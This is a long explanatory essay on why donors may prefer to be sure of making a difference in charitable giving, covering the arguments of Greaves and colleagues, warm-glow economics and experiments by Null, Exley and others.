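# Wanting to be sure you made a difference: warm glow, "fuzzies and utilons", and the motives behind risk-averse giving

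## What does it mean to want to be sure you made a difference?

Difference-making risk aversion is a preference for doing a modest amount of good with near certainty over a gamble that would do more good on average. Economists have studied related behaviour in donors, and philosophers disagree about whether the preference is really a concern for other people. The question comes up most often in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues named the preference and illustrated it with two imaginary donors in *On the desire to make a difference* (2022), which *Philosophical Studies* published in 2024.

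The first donor, Mustafa, has $1,000 to give and is choosing between two charities. The main argument for the Against Malaria Foundation, which hands out bednets, is that it saves young children's lives. The main argument for the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, which treats children for parasitic worms, is that the children then attend more school. Mustafa thinks the malaria charity is slightly better on average, but he also thinks each charity has a 50% chance of doing no net good in the long run. If he gives everything to one charity, he has a 50% risk of achieving nothing. If he splits the money, and the charities' chances of failure are independent, the risk drops to 25%, because both would have to fail.

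Some invented numbers show what the split costs. Say the full $1,000 does 11 units of good at charity A if A's work succeeds, and 10 units at charity B if B's does, and that half the money does half the good. Four cases are then equally likely:

| | Both work | Only A works | Only B works | Neither works | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to A | 11 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 5.5 |
| Even split | 10.5 | 5.5 | 5 | 0 | 5.25 |

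The last column gives each option's expected value, the average of its possible results weighted by their probabilities. On expected value alone, Mustafa should give everything to A. Splitting the money lowers the expected value by a quarter of a unit but halves the chance that his $1,000 does nothing.

Risk aversion would explain why he might accept that trade. A person who is averse to risk in some quantity prefers a fixed amount of it to a gamble with the same average, for example a certain $100 to equal chances of $50 and $150. One standard way to model this is with a curve that flattens as the quantity grows, and Greaves and colleagues use the square root as their example. If Mustafa values the square root of the good he does, giving everything to A scores half of √11, or about 1.66. Splitting the money scores a quarter of (√10.5 + √5.5 + √5), or about 1.96, so he splits it. Charity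 A would have to do a little over 24 units of good, against B's 10, before he preferred giving it everything to dividing the money evenly.

The case for splitting depends heavily on the two doubts being independent. If a single unknown fact determined whether the charities both worked or both failed, splitting would still leave a 50% chance of achieving nothing, with a lower average benefit, and Mustafa would have no reason to choose it. Greaves defends the assumption in a talk also titled *On the desire to make a difference*, pointing out that one charity saves lives and the other improves them, so the reasons for doubt are likely to differ.

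It is less obvious why the curve should flatten at all. With money, it flattens because an extra dollar does less for people the richer they are. *Risk aversion*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, notes that returns to altruistic effort diminish much more slowly. The square-root donor values a second unit of good at only 41% of the first, although the child who receives it may need it just as badly.

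The numbers in the table measure the difference Mustafa makes by giving instead of doing nothing, so they also depend on what "doing nothing" means. Here it means leaving the money in the bank. Suppose instead that he has a standing order that sends the $1,000 to A every year, so that A gets the money if he does nothing. Switching to a split would then change the outcome by −0.5, −5.5, +5 or 0 units, an average loss of a quarter of a unit with a wide spread around it. A risk-averse donor would now leave the standing order alone, so the preference has reversed even though the charities and the odds are the same. Greaves and colleagues grant the "do nothing" baseline for the sake of argument, but note that anyone who doubts it makes sense has a reason to reject this kind of preference from the outset.

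### Risk in the difference and risk in the world

Evie, the second donor, also has $1,000. She accepts that preventing premature human extinction has the highest expected value of anything she could fund, and that her gift has perhaps a one in a trillion trillion chance of preventing it. She could instead give to a global health charity, where her gift would be far more likely to do some good, though a much smaller amount.

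If the health gift does one unit of good for certain, then at these odds the extinction gift matches it in expected value once humanity's survival is worth 10²⁴ units. For a donor who values the square root of the difference she makes, survival has to be worth 10⁴⁸ units for the two gifts to match.

Greaves and colleagues report that many people in positions like these split their gifts and choose the health charity, even when they agree that the alternative has the higher expected value. When pressed, many of them cite risk. The authors acknowledge that their evidence for this is anecdotal.

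But citing risk only helps if the risk is in the donor's own contribution. Greaves had drawn this contrast some years earlier in an interview on the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, published as *Philosopher Hilary Greaves on moral cluelessness, population ethics, probability within a multiverse* (Wiblin and Harris 2018). She said that humanity will either go extinct prematurely or not, and that one person's contribution has a minuscule chance of deciding which. Anyone who badly wants to be certain of having made a difference should therefore avoid work on extinction risk. But risk aversion normally means something closer to aversion to risk in how much value the universe contains. A person with that attitude gives extra weight to avoiding very bad outcomes, and so has more reason than a risk-neutral person to work against extinction. Her argument requires only that extinction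 be worse than survival, not that it be enormously worse.

Mustafa's case for splitting also fails when the risk that matters is risk to the total good in the world. If the world contains 1,000 units of good without him and we apply the square root to the total, giving everything to A scores 31.710 and splitting scores 31.706. His gift is so small compared with that total that the curve is almost straight over the range of possible outcomes, so the option with the higher average scores higher. With these numbers, a background of only a dozen units is enough to make giving everything to A the better option.

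On extinction, the paper makes a more guarded claim than the interview, that risk aversion about the world "can go either way". In a toy example, the world contains 10,000 units of good if humanity survives and 100 if it does not. A health gift adds one unit in either case. A preventive gift lowers the chance of extinction by one in 9,900, which is also worth one unit on average. A risk-averse donor might score each outcome by the square root of the world's total. If the chance of extinction starts at 2%, the preventive gift adds about 0.0091 to the average score and the health gift about 0.0059. If it starts at 20%, the preventive gift still adds about 0.0091, but the health gift adds about 0.0140, because it also does good if humanity goes extinct, when each unit raises the score most. The argument for prevention also assumes that survival is the better outcome, and Robert Wiblin, who conducted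 the interview, mentioned that some people doubt whether the future will be good on balance. A donor who worries about the state of the world may therefore choose either charity, depending on what she believes about the future, and she has no general reason to pick the one that is surest to show a result.

Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* (2023) models both attitudes. Its opening example compares a 99% chance of saving 10 people with a 1% chance of saving 1,200. The second option has the higher expected value, 12 lives to 9.9, but it will almost certainly save nobody. In the full model, a donor who wants to avoid the worst states of the world values projects to reduce extinction risk at five to a hundred times the next-best option, provided that the benefits last 10,000 to 100,000 years. Aversion to making no difference has the opposite effect.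 Suppose a donor will give up saving 10 people for certain for a chance of saving 1,000 only if that chance is at least 3%, whereas a risk-neutral donor would accept anything above 1%. In one of the models, that fairly mild aversion rules out every extinction project in the study. The sizes of these effects depend on guesses about how long the benefits last and how often projects backfire, and Rethink Priorities describes its models as works in progress, so the directions of the effects are more trustworthy than their sizes.

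The phrase "making a difference" also turned out to be ambiguous in the modelling. A gift to prevent extinction might count only if it averts a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, or as soon as it lowers the odds of one. On the looser reading, Evie is much more likely to make a difference, since she could be fairly confident that her gift lowered the risk (though perhaps not certain, because some projects might raise it). People who share her reluctance seem to have the stricter reading in mind, since they hope to do more than make a disaster slightly less likely.

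### What the wish is for

Greaves and Wiblin also discussed how certain the safe option is. Wiblin suggested that donors to bednet charities feel certain of having saved one life, but that life also has long-run consequences, which are no easier to predict than the effects of work on extinction. Greaves agreed. She was "pretty sure" that the long-run effects do not cancel out, and she conceded that simple models treat the impact of anti-poverty work as known when it is not. If that is right, nobody can be sure of the total difference they make. A bednet donor can be fairly sure only of the near-term effect, that a child who would have died of malaria did not.

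In the same conversation, Greaves also pointed out that a donor who simply disliked variation in her impact ought to love work on extinction risk, because she could be almost certain of having no impact. Wiblin replied that the people he had met wanted to be highly confident of having a small positive impact. That seems the better description, because they mind having no impact rather than variation as such.

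Two other wishes are easy to mistake for this one. The first is the wish to be the person who acts. Greaves and colleagues describe Jacinta, who passes a pond where a child is in danger of drowning. There is room for only one rescuer, and a bystander called Abdullah would do the job better, but Jacinta jumps in first because she wants to be the rescuer. Mustafa shows no sign of this wish. He will never hang a bednet himself, and he is content for strangers to do it with his money.

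The other wish is to make a large difference. Jon, in the same paper, hears of a landslide in a neighbouring town. If it is severe, his help will save six people and 14 will still die. If it is mild, his help will save two and one will die. Jon hopes it is severe, because then he would save more people. Wanting to make a large difference is no reason to play safe, and in Evie's position it would favour the gamble. A donor who maximises the expected difference she makes, with no aversion to risk, will choose exactly as someone who maximises the expected good of the world would. Mustafa and Evie choose differently because they want to be sure of making some difference, even if it is a smaller one.

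Many people prefer the health charity for reasons other than this wish, so the choice alone doesn't reveal a donor's motive. Some don't believe the arguments that extinction work has the higher expected value. Some think that compassion or justice gives the global poor a stronger claim. Others are uneasy about how uncertain the probabilities are, a separate attitude that economists call ambiguity aversion. For example, people with this attitude would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mixture. Health charities can run randomised trials, whereas the probability that a donation prevents extinction can feel like a made-up number, as Greaves put it in her talk.

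If the wish for assurance is real, it has several possible explanations. One is the "warm glow", a pleasant feeling that economists say comes from giving itself. Greaves and colleagues, who argue that the preference cannot be pure benevolence, suspect a desire for a meaningful life. A donor who has kept children from dying of malaria has done something significant, while one whose gift to prevent extinction changed nothing may feel that the sacrifice was for nothing. There might also be a moral reason to care about the good one actually brings about, in addition to how well the world goes. Or the preference might have little to do with charity and come from a general habit of judging any gamble by its gains and losses from a fixed starting point.

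These explanations can have different implications in practice. If a donor wants a good feeling, she only needs to believe that her gift worked, even if it didn't. If she wants meaning, it should matter whether the gift did work, even if she never finds out. If she has a moral reason, it should still persuade her after she reflects on it, whereas a mere habit might not survive reflection. And if her preference comes from a habit of counting from a starting point, it should disappear when the starting point moves, as Mustafa's preference for splitting did once he had a standing order.

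## Does the warm glow of giving explain the wish?

*Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods* (Andreoni, 1990), which builds on a model Andreoni had published a year earlier, uses the warm glow to explain why people keep giving to a charity that other people, or the state, already fund. Economists did not invent the idea to explain attitudes to risk.

Earlier models assumed that a donor cares only about her own consumption, x, and the total the charity receives, G. Such a donor, called a pure altruist, doesn't mind who gives the money. If the government taxes her $10 and passes it to the charity, she gives $10 less, because a dollar from the government helps the charity as much as a dollar from her. Economists call this fall in giving crowd-out, and here it is complete. Real donors cut their gifts by much less when public funding rose, so the model was missing something.

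Andreoni added the donor's own gift, g, to the things she can care about. EconPort's *Impure Altruism and Warm Glow* describes the three kinds of donor this allows for. A pure altruist cares about x and G. A pure warm-glow giver cares about x and g, but not about the charity's total. Andreoni called these preferences "egoistic". An impure altruist cares about x, G and g, so every dollar she gives counts twice, once as part of the charity's total and once as her own gift.

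A formula from Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2017), in *Why Do People Give?*, makes it possible to compare them:

U = (1 − α − β) ln x + α ln G + β ln g

Here α is the weight the donor puts on the charity's total, β is the weight on her own gift, and the rest goes on her own consumption. Take a donor with 100 to spend whose α and β add up to 0.5. If nobody else gives, G and g are the same number, and she gives 50 whichever way the weight falls. Now tax her 10 and pass it to the charity:

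| Donor | Gift before the tax | Gift after the tax | Cut in her gift | Charity's new total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure altruist (α = 0.5, β = 0) | 50 | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Impure altruist (α = 0.4, β = 0.1) | 50 | 41.2 | 8.8 | 51.2 |
| Pure warm-glow giver (α = 0, β = 0.5) | 50 | 45 | 5 | 55 |

The pure altruist wanted the charity to have 50 and wanted to keep 50 herself, and she can still have both by giving 40. The warm-glow giver gives half of whatever she has left. The impure altruist gets no glow from paying the tax, so she doesn't cut her gift by the full amount.

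How much the impure altruist cuts her gift after the tax also depends on how much other people give. If others already provide 50, she gives 34.5 before the tax and 28.2 after it, a cut of 6.3, while a pure altruist would still cut her gift by the full 10. The more the charity already has, the less her dollar adds to the α term, so more of her reason for giving the last dollar comes from the glow.

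This gave Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues a prediction to test, one that Andreoni had not designed the model to fit. Earlier experiments had measured crowd-out at only one level of giving by others, and one measurement isn't enough to identify the donor's motives. Crowd-out of 80%, for example, could come from either an impure altruist who cares mostly about the total or a pure warm-glow giver with β = 0.8.

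The researchers paired each of 85 students at the University of Pittsburgh with a child whose home had just suffered a serious fire. The Red Cross would bring the child books, paid for by a fixed sum from a foundation and whatever the student chose to add from the $40 or $46 the researchers provided. Nobody else was buying books for that child. To measure crowd-out, the researchers raised the foundation's contribution by $6 and cut the student's money by $6. When the foundation's contribution went from $4 to $10, crowd-out was 97%, statistically indistinguishable from complete. When it went from $28 to $34, crowd-out was 82%. Impure altruism predicts such a fall, although the statistical evidence for it is moderate (p = 0.07).

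The glow was weak, with an estimated weight of 0.021, against 0.594 for the total the child received. Individually, 37 of the students looked like pure altruists, 33 like impure altruists and eight like pure warm-glow givers. But each student was one of only two contributors, which is unlike most giving. The estimates imply that once others had provided about $62 for the books, a typical student with $40 would give another dollar only for the glow. A donor to a large charity is far beyond that point, so even a weak taste for the glow could account for much of what she gives.

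### A glow that depends on results

In Andreoni's model, the warm glow depends on the size of the gift and not on whether the gift works, so it gives donors no reason to prefer a safe charity.

Suppose a donor has decided to give 50. One charity will turn it into 50 units of good for certain, and another has an even chance of producing 110 units or nothing. The β term is the same for both, so a pure warm-glow giver is indifferent. The α term responds only to risk in the total. With this formula, a donor moved only by the α term picks the gamble once other people have provided more than 250 units, for the same reason that Mustafa had no reason to split his gift when he considered all the good in the world. An impure altruist also picks the gamble, because the glow is the same either way and only the total affects the choice.

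The glow favours the safe charity only if it depends on what the donor's own gift achieves, or on what she believes it achieves, and if each extra unit of good adds less glow than the last. If her glow were the square root of the good she did, her expected glow would be 7.1 from the safe charity and 5.2 from the gamble.

Duncan (2004), in *A theory of impact philanthropy*, modelled an "impact philanthropist", a donor who wants to make a difference personally. Niehaus (2017), in *A Theory of Good Intentions*, expresses that difference as how well off the beneficiary is minus how well off he would have been if the donor had considered only herself and not helped.

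Other donors can take away an impact philanthropist's opportunity to make a difference. If a village needs one well and a stranger pays for it first, a pure altruist is pleased, but an impact philanthropist is disappointed. Duncan concludes that cooperation among impact philanthropists can reduce the total they give. He also expects them to quarrel with charities, because a charity would rather spread a donation across many goods, while the donor wants to fund one.

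That last prediction counts against explaining Mustafa this way, since he wants to spread his money. Wanting an impact also doesn't make a person cautious, so the caution must have another cause.

Niehaus looks instead at what donors believe. Someone who gives money to feed children on another continent will not see them eat, so her satisfaction can only come from thinking that they did. In his model, a donor believes the most pleasant thing that the evidence doesn't rule out. She is realistic about her chances of hearing bad news, but if she hears nothing, she concludes that the gift worked.

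For example, suppose a charity's projects fail half the time and one failure in five becomes public. The donor expects bad news 10% of the time. She enjoys the full glow the other 90% of the time, although projects succeed only half the time. She would rather have no feedback at all, and the only research she wants to do before giving is research that would warn her of a failure that will become public. Niehaus adds that evidence from a charity can only discourage an impact philanthropist, because she already thinks as well of its work as she can.

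This donor wants to be sure that she won't be disappointed, which is different from wanting to be sure that she helped. If failures stay hidden, she should be happy to take the gamble, since she will believe in the 110 units whatever happens. Taken literally, the model even makes Evie's gift to prevent extinction attractive, because if humanity survives, nobody can prove that her $1,000 wasn't decisive. People don't seem to behave this way. But Niehaus treats his all-or-nothing limit on belief as an extreme case of a more general idea, that less plausible things take more effort to believe. Under the general version, the bednets have an advantage, because it takes hardly any effort to believe that they worked.

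### Donors who face risk

In *Warm Glow, Information, and Inefficient Charitable Giving*, Null tried to separate warm glow from risk aversion by observing how people divide a gift. She recruited 205 members of Kiwanis, Lions and Rotary clubs in California and asked each to divide $100 of research money among their club and three development charities, CARE, Mercy Corps and Oxfam America. She carried out one randomly chosen decision.

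When Null matched gifts to the three charities equally, 70% of the members gave something to each. She then changed the rates, so that one charity received an extra 50 cents for each dollar, a second received $1 and the third $1.50. Anyone who regarded the charities as interchangeable and cared only about the total should have moved everything to the best-matched charity they supported, but only 14 people did. Those who moved only some of their money, or moved it the wrong way, gave up matching funds worth about a quarter of the gifts.

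Next, Null introduced a 20% risk that a charity's matching funds would not arrive, with a separate draw for each charity. Members could buy a guarantee for 12.5 cents per 50 cents of matching funds, although the average loss without it was only 10 cents. Among the people who had split their gifts inefficiently, she classed 29 as risk averse because they spread their money more evenly once the risk appeared or, where that test was inconclusive, because they bought the guarantee. She attributed the inefficient splitting of the other 60, about two-thirds, to warm glow. When she repeated the experiment with 191 laboratory volunteers, the share attributed to warm glow was slightly more than half.

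The 60 are weak evidence about feelings, because Null didn't measure any. Chan, Knowles and colleagues (2021) point out in *Cost-(in)effective public good provision* that she assumed anyone who gave inefficiently and was not risk averse was seeking a warm glow. Someone who divided money equally out of habit would be put in the same group, and over 80% of those who supported more than one charity did divide their money equally. Null also defines warm glow more narrowly than Andreoni does. In her version, givers get a separate glow from each charity, which fades as the gift to that charity grows. A glow from the total amount given would be no reason to split the money.

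The risk-averse group is better evidence about the wish for assurance. Null describes them as averse to risk in the public good, but a gift of $100 is too small for that attitude to matter. They seem to have minded the risk in their own contribution. Seven of the 14 people who had put everything into the best-matched charity also spread their money once there was a risk, giving up matching funds. These seven had shown no taste for variety before, so a separate glow for each charity is an unlikely explanation. Seven is a small number, though, and they might still have wanted the good feeling of a gift that worked.

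Null's participants were also more willing to pay to guarantee a benefit than to increase one. About 65% bought the guarantee. Null also offered to reveal, for $5, which charity would receive a $3 match instead of $1.50, but only 41% of those whose gifts would have gained from the information bought it. This looks like a preference for assurance over impact, but some of it was probably confusion, because 40% also turned down similar information when their own profit depended on it.

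Chan and colleagues found a connection between warm glow and inefficient giving in an experiment where splitting could not provide any assurance. Participants divided money among four projects with different returns. In the versions with uncertainty, the ranges never overlapped, so the better project's worst return still beat the next one's best. People identified in a separate task as warm-glow givers or impure altruists still gave less efficiently than those identified as non-donors. Adding risk lowered total contributions but had no detectable effect on how efficiently people divided them. Some donors therefore split their money even when doing so makes their giving no safer, so splitting a gift doesn't by itself show that a donor wants assurance.

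A choice between real charities comes closer to Evie's position. Schoenegger and Costa-Gomes (2022), in *Sure-thing vs. probabilistic charitable giving*, recruited a representative sample of 1,506 people in the UK and analysed the responses of the 1,245 who passed attention checks. Each participant could give up to 75 pence to either a "sure-thing" charity, which provided deworming, cash transfers or bednets, or a "probabilistic" charity, which worked on pandemics, nuclear war or risks from AI. About 36% gave something, and 84.7% of those chose the sure-thing charity.

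The researchers had expected cautious people and warm-glow donors to favour the sure thing. To measure caution, they let participants earn 2 pence for each box they opened, knowing that one of the 25 boxes held a "bomb" that would wipe out their winnings. People who stopped early were no more likely to choose the sure-thing charity, and further tests indicated that any effect was negligible. This counts against the idea that the preference is just general caution about gambles, unless caution with pennies is a poor guide to caution in giving. The result on whether warm-glow donors favoured the sure thing was inconclusive.

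In a later task, each participant saw one charity at random. Of those who saw a sure-thing charity, 36.3% gave, compared with 22.8% of those who saw a probabilistic one. The researchers identified pure altruists from what people recalled about their past giving. These participants were relatively more willing to support the probabilistic charities, which fits the theory that people who care about total good will accept worse odds. Warm-glow donors showed no clear preference for either type.

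A simpler explanation for much of the preference for sure things is that many donors may have picked the charity they thought did more good, rather than giving up some good for assurance. Donors tended to rate the impact of the charity they chose highly, whether it was probabilistic or a sure thing. A separate group of 101 people also saw only a modest gap in the odds. They rated the sure-thing charities' likelihood of success at between 5.9 and 7.4 out of 10 and the probabilistic ones' at a little over 4, which is far from one chance in a trillion trillion.

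Donors may also cite risk as an excuse not to give. Exley (2016), in *Excusing Selfishness in Charitable Giving*, tested this with 100 students at Stanford. She first found the donation to the American Red Cross that each student valued as much as $10 for themselves, which averaged $17.30. Her main analysis covers 57 students, because almost all the others would not give up the $10 even for a $30 donation. She then asked how much they valued a chance of that donation, and how much they valued a chance of the $10.

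When the students chose between a risky donation and a certain one, with none of their own money at stake, they treated risk to the charity almost exactly as they treated risk to their own payoff. A 5% risk that the charity would get nothing reduced the donation's value by 8% when the alternative was a certain donation, but by 32% when the alternative was money for themselves. The students also tolerated more risk to their own payoff when the alternative was a certain donation, which distrust of charities can't easily explain.

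Excuses like these can't account for Mustafa or Evie, who have already parted with their $1,000 and are only deciding where it goes. For them, the relevant part of Exley's experiment is the comparison between two donations, and it supports only some of the preference. The students disliked a small risk of failure, as Mustafa dislikes a large one. But they valued small chances of success at more than the average payoff, for the charity much as for themselves. If that carried over to real giving, it would make long shots more appealing. (Exley's smallest chance was 5%, so her results can't show what people do with Evie's odds.)

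More recent work suggests that people do not always treat risk to others as they treat risk to themselves. In *I Choose For You* (Agranov, Echenique and Saito, 2026), participants chose lotteries for another person at a cost to themselves. The most common pattern was to be more averse to risk for the other person than for oneself. When the choices cost nothing, fewer people showed this pattern and the results were less consistent across tasks. The researchers take costly choices to be the better measure of what people want for others. Exley's results suggest another possibility, that people discount a risky benefit to someone else because they are paying for it.

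Motives are even harder to identify from surveys. The NonProfit Times' *Data Shows Donors As Risk Averse As Fundraisers* reports a July 2025 survey of 1,139 American donors in which only 17% preferred to support less tangible kinds of help, such as human rights work or changing laws. A donor could dislike intangible work for many reasons besides its chance of failure.

We can better tell whether a donor wants the result or the feeling by looking at whether her choices depend on what she expects to find out afterwards. Niehaus cites an experiment by Jhunjhunwala in which people put more effort into comparing charities before giving if they knew they would later see a ranking. Someone who cared only about the outcome would have no reason to work harder because a ranking was coming. However, the experiment measured effort and did not offer a choice between a safe charity and a gamble. A more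 direct test would offer that choice and vary whether donors learn the outcome. If a donor wants the feeling, the safe charity should appeal to her much less when she knows she won't find out what happened.

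## Is the wish self-regarding?

In 2016 a member of the Effective Altruism Forum described a donor called Alex, who expects to give away $1 million over a lifetime. Giving the money to a poverty charity would save 250 lives, at $4,000 each. Giving it to an organisation that works on existential risk would probably change nothing, but Alex estimates that it would save 2,500 lives on average. Alex chooses the poverty charity because the other gift is so unlikely to matter. The writer suspected that this was a kind of "moral narcissism", and admitted to having given in much the same way.

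One commenter replied that whether the choice is selfish depends on Alex's reasons. It is selfish if Alex believes the other gift is morally better but finds this one more satisfying, but not if Alex sees a moral reason to prefer more robust results.

### Whose difference it is

Greaves and colleagues make a more careful charge. In their sense, a purely benevolent person prefers one thing to another exactly when, and because, it is better. Purely benevolent people therefore share an aim. The wish to make a difference is agent-relative, meaning its aim varies from person to person, because each person wants to be the one who makes the difference.

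Jacinta, who jumps into the pond ahead of Abdullah, a better rescuer, shows how the two can conflict. She counts only what she brings about herself. If she compared the outcomes of jumping in and staying out, she would find that jumping in makes things worse, and she would leave the rescue to him. Greaves and colleagues think her preference is morally inappropriate as well as non-benevolent. But this criticism doesn't apply to Mustafa or Evie, who already judge their gifts by comparing outcomes.

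Hayley Clatterbuck, who defended the preference in a 2024 essay for Rethink Priorities' Worldview Investigation Team (WIT), doubts that it has to be about oneself. She imagines Jane, a major philanthropist who moves millions of dollars from child malnutrition to improving conditions on insect farms. Jane thinks there is only a 1% chance that the insects are sentient, but there are so many of them that she expects to do more good on average. Many people would object that she is almost certainly wasting the money, and they wouldn't be objecting out of concern for the meaning of Jane's life.

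The example shows that a person can want assurance about a stranger's gift. It is weaker evidence for a moral principle, because people may also object that Jane took money away from malnourished children, doubt her figures, or think that insects matter very little.

Clatterbuck also suggests that being the actual cause of something good may have moral value. Suppose Sam and Pam both drive home drunk, each with a 10% chance of killing someone. Sam gets home safely and Pam hits a child. Most people judge Pam more harshly, although both took the same risk. If results count in the same way for good deeds, a donor whose gift saved a child has done something better than a donor whose equally promising gift failed. Utilitarians commonly reject such judgements, which Clatterbuck calls as controversial as they are common. Her argument needs a further step, because a donor could value being the cause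 and still gamble on causing a great deal of good. Clatterbuck answers that it often makes sense to secure some of what one values.

In the comments on the essay, the philosopher Richard Chappell raised an example from MacAskill's book *Doing Good Better*, in which someone pushes a paramedic aside to save a life himself, less competently. Clatterbuck agreed that this was a very difficult objection and suggested two amendments. One was that it may be valuable for somebody to make a difference, but not for that person to be me. The other was that a person may earn credit only if she didn't make the good result less likely.

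The first amendment removes the self-regard, but also much of the reason for caution, since plenty of other donors are already making a difference. The second rules out pushing the paramedic and still lets Mustafa and Evie choose the safer option. However, it still places value on having been the cause oneself, so the concern remains agent-relative.

### Whether the safe choice is worse for the world

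An agent-relative wish might be harmless if it never led anyone to do less good. Jon hopes for a severe landslide so that he can save more people, which Greaves and colleagues attribute to "personal moral glory". They compare him to a patient who hopes for an illness that would take 20 years off his life rather than one that would take three, because therapy would restore six years in the first case and two in the second. But Jon can't choose how severe the landslide is, so his hope doesn't affect what he does.

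To show that the wish for assurance does affect what people do, Greaves and colleagues use an example called "Swap and sweeten", in which the results depend on a fair coin:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Good in the world if the donor does nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Good in the world if she chooses A | 20 | 10 |
| Good in the world if she chooses B | 10 | 20 + x |
| Difference she makes with A | 10 | 10 |
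| Difference she makes with B | 0 | 20 + x |

We can think of heads as a good harvest and tails as a failed one. A does the same amount of good either way. B is like an emergency grain store, which does a great deal of good if the harvest fails and none otherwise.

With A, the world has equal chances of ending up at 10 or 20, and with B, at 10 or 20 + x. If x were zero, the two options would offer the world exactly the same chances and would differ only in which side of the coin led to which result. If x is positive, B stochastically dominates A, meaning that B is at least as likely to reach every level of goodness and more likely to reach some level. Greaves and colleagues argue that anyone who cares only about how good the world is must therefore choose B.

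A donor who wants to be sure of making a difference may choose A, because B has an even chance of making none. If she values the square root of the difference she makes, A scores √10 and B scores half of √(20 + x), so she chooses A whenever x is below 20. The working paper gives this threshold as 2.5, which doesn't follow from the formula. With x at 19, she chooses equal chances of 10 and 20 for the world over equal chances of 10 and 39. The Jane case doesn't help show whether her wish is self-regarding, because an onlooker who judged other people's gifts the same way would also recommend A.

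Clatterbuck accepts the argument but thinks it doesn't apply to many real choices. For B to dominate A, doing nothing has to turn out between 10 and 10 + x units better on heads than on tails, so the gamble has to succeed just when the world would otherwise be worse. She thinks this is probably not true of splitting a gift between charities, or of choosing to fund work on malaria over work on extinction risk.

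A result by the philosopher Christian Tarsney makes this less reassuring. If we are uncertain enough about how much good the world will contain regardless of what we do, the option with the higher expected value will usually dominate the safer one, unless its chance of success is minuscule. Evie's one in a trillion trillion chance may be small enough to be an exception, but Mustafa's 50% chance is not. Clatterbuck notes that in many of Tarsney's cases neither option dominates given any particular state of the rest of the world, and that some people may therefore distrust the result.

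Clatterbuck also suggests that someone who cares only about the world might adopt caution as a rule of thumb. We know much more about what a gift will add than about how much good the world will contain, so perhaps we should concentrate on adding something. But this rule ignores information that matters. For example, if you owe a violent bookmaker $1,000 by tomorrow and have $950, you should make safe bets, but if you have only $100, you should try a long shot. She thinks the rule works, but "not always, maybe not very often".

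Evie can still reply that the table may leave out part of what makes a world good. Tim and Jim enjoy the same total happiness, but Tim's life starts badly and improves, while Jim's starts well and declines. Many people think Tim has the better life. If improvement is valuable in itself, a purely benevolent person should care about it. But improvement over time is different from making a difference. A bednet that keeps a child alive and work that prevents extinction both prevent losses, so valuing improvement gives Evie no clear reason to choose one over the other.

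Greaves and colleagues' second argument is about people acting together. Rio and Renzo can each choose a safe project, which saves two lives but does harm equivalent to losing x lives, or a risky one, which saves either four lives or none. The risky projects depend on opposite conditions, so if both men choose them, exactly one will succeed. If each values the square root of the good he does himself, he will choose the safe project whenever x is below 1. If x is 0.5, they save the equivalent of three lives between them, whereas two risky projects would have saved four for certain. They would avoid this loss if they cared about what they achieved together.

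Purely benevolent people can also get in each other's way. Two friends who want to meet for lunch may go to different restaurants because each is wrong about where the other will be. Greaves and colleagues blame that failure on false beliefs, whereas Rio and Renzo agree about all the facts and probabilities. Greaves and colleagues also raise a harder case for their argument. Hong and Liu both care only about the total number of lives saved, but Hong is averse to risk in that total and Liu isn't. That difference alone can lead them to an outcome that is certainly worse than another they could have had. Greaves and colleagues suggest that either Hong or Liu isn't truly benevolent or the definition should exclude such cases. They admit that the collective argument isn't conclusive, and it seems weaker than the argument from dominance, which needs only one person.

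### The appeal to meaning

Greaves and colleagues suspect that a desire for a meaningful life is behind the preference, and they think this desire undermines itself. Many of these donors want their lives to have meaning through benevolence. Once they learn that their caution conflicts with benevolence, they can't coherently expect caution to provide that meaning. They would be settling for a "semi-egoistic halfway house".

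This works only against donors who wanted their meaning to come from benevolence. A donor who finds meaning in a particular child being alive because of her can accept the argument about dominance and still buy bednets. Clatterbuck adds that a desire for meaning could be a wish to be the hero or a wish to do something valuable, which might be thoroughly altruistic. She finds it more plausible that meaning matters morally for humanity as a whole. She thinks it would be a tragic waste if everyone's resources went towards preventing a catastrophe that was never going to happen. That is a reason for humanity to spread its efforts, but it doesn't require each donor to be sure that her own gift made a difference.

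The psychology is also only a hypothesis, and Greaves and colleagues apply it to many donors but not all. And a preference can fail to be benevolent without being selfish or wrong. A person who keeps her promise, even though breaking it would lead two strangers to keep theirs, has an agent-relative aim, but that doesn't make her selfish. Greaves and colleagues allow for moral considerations other than benevolence and do not condemn the preference in general. Greaves said the message of her talk was to be careful with the language of making a difference, not to avoid making one.

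They do think this defence is weaker here than in some other cases. In a thought experiment by Bernard Williams, Jim can save a group of captives only by shooting one of them. Many philosophers think he has a strong moral reason not to shoot, even though shooting would be the benevolent choice. If Jim refused, he wouldn't claim to be acting out of benevolence, whereas donors who want to make a difference often believe that they are.

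### Caution without self-regard

Some donors may avoid risk without caring who makes the difference. Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, argues that ordinary risk avoidance can be a good reason to split a gift. In her model, a cautious person gives extra weight to worse results, for example by squaring the probability of doing better than the minimum.

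Suppose a donor has $200 for two charities. Each $100 does two units of good if the charity is effective and one unit if it isn't, and each charity has an even chance of being effective. Every way of dividing the money has an expected value of 3 units. If she gives it all to one charity, she is sure of 2 units and has a 50% chance of 2 more, which the cautious person scores as 2 + 0.5² × 2, or 2.5. If she splits the money equally and the chances are independent, the score is 2 + 0.75² + 0.25², or about 2.63. If exactly one of the charities is certain to be effective, splitting equally guarantees 3 units.

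This assumes that nothing else in the world is uncertain. When other things are uncertain, Buchak finds three exceptions. If one charity insures against an existing danger, such as a disease that may or may not be present, it should get everything. Very wide uncertainty brings back Tarsney's result, which favours the charity with the higher expected value. And if everyone else supports one charity, a donor can best spread the total by giving all her money to the other. Mustafa's gift is again too small for this argument, which better fits very large gifts or everyone's donations taken together. But Buchak suggests that many people assume the rest of the world is fixed, so the argument may still explain why small donors split their gifts, and they would be doing so through an oversight rather than self-regard.

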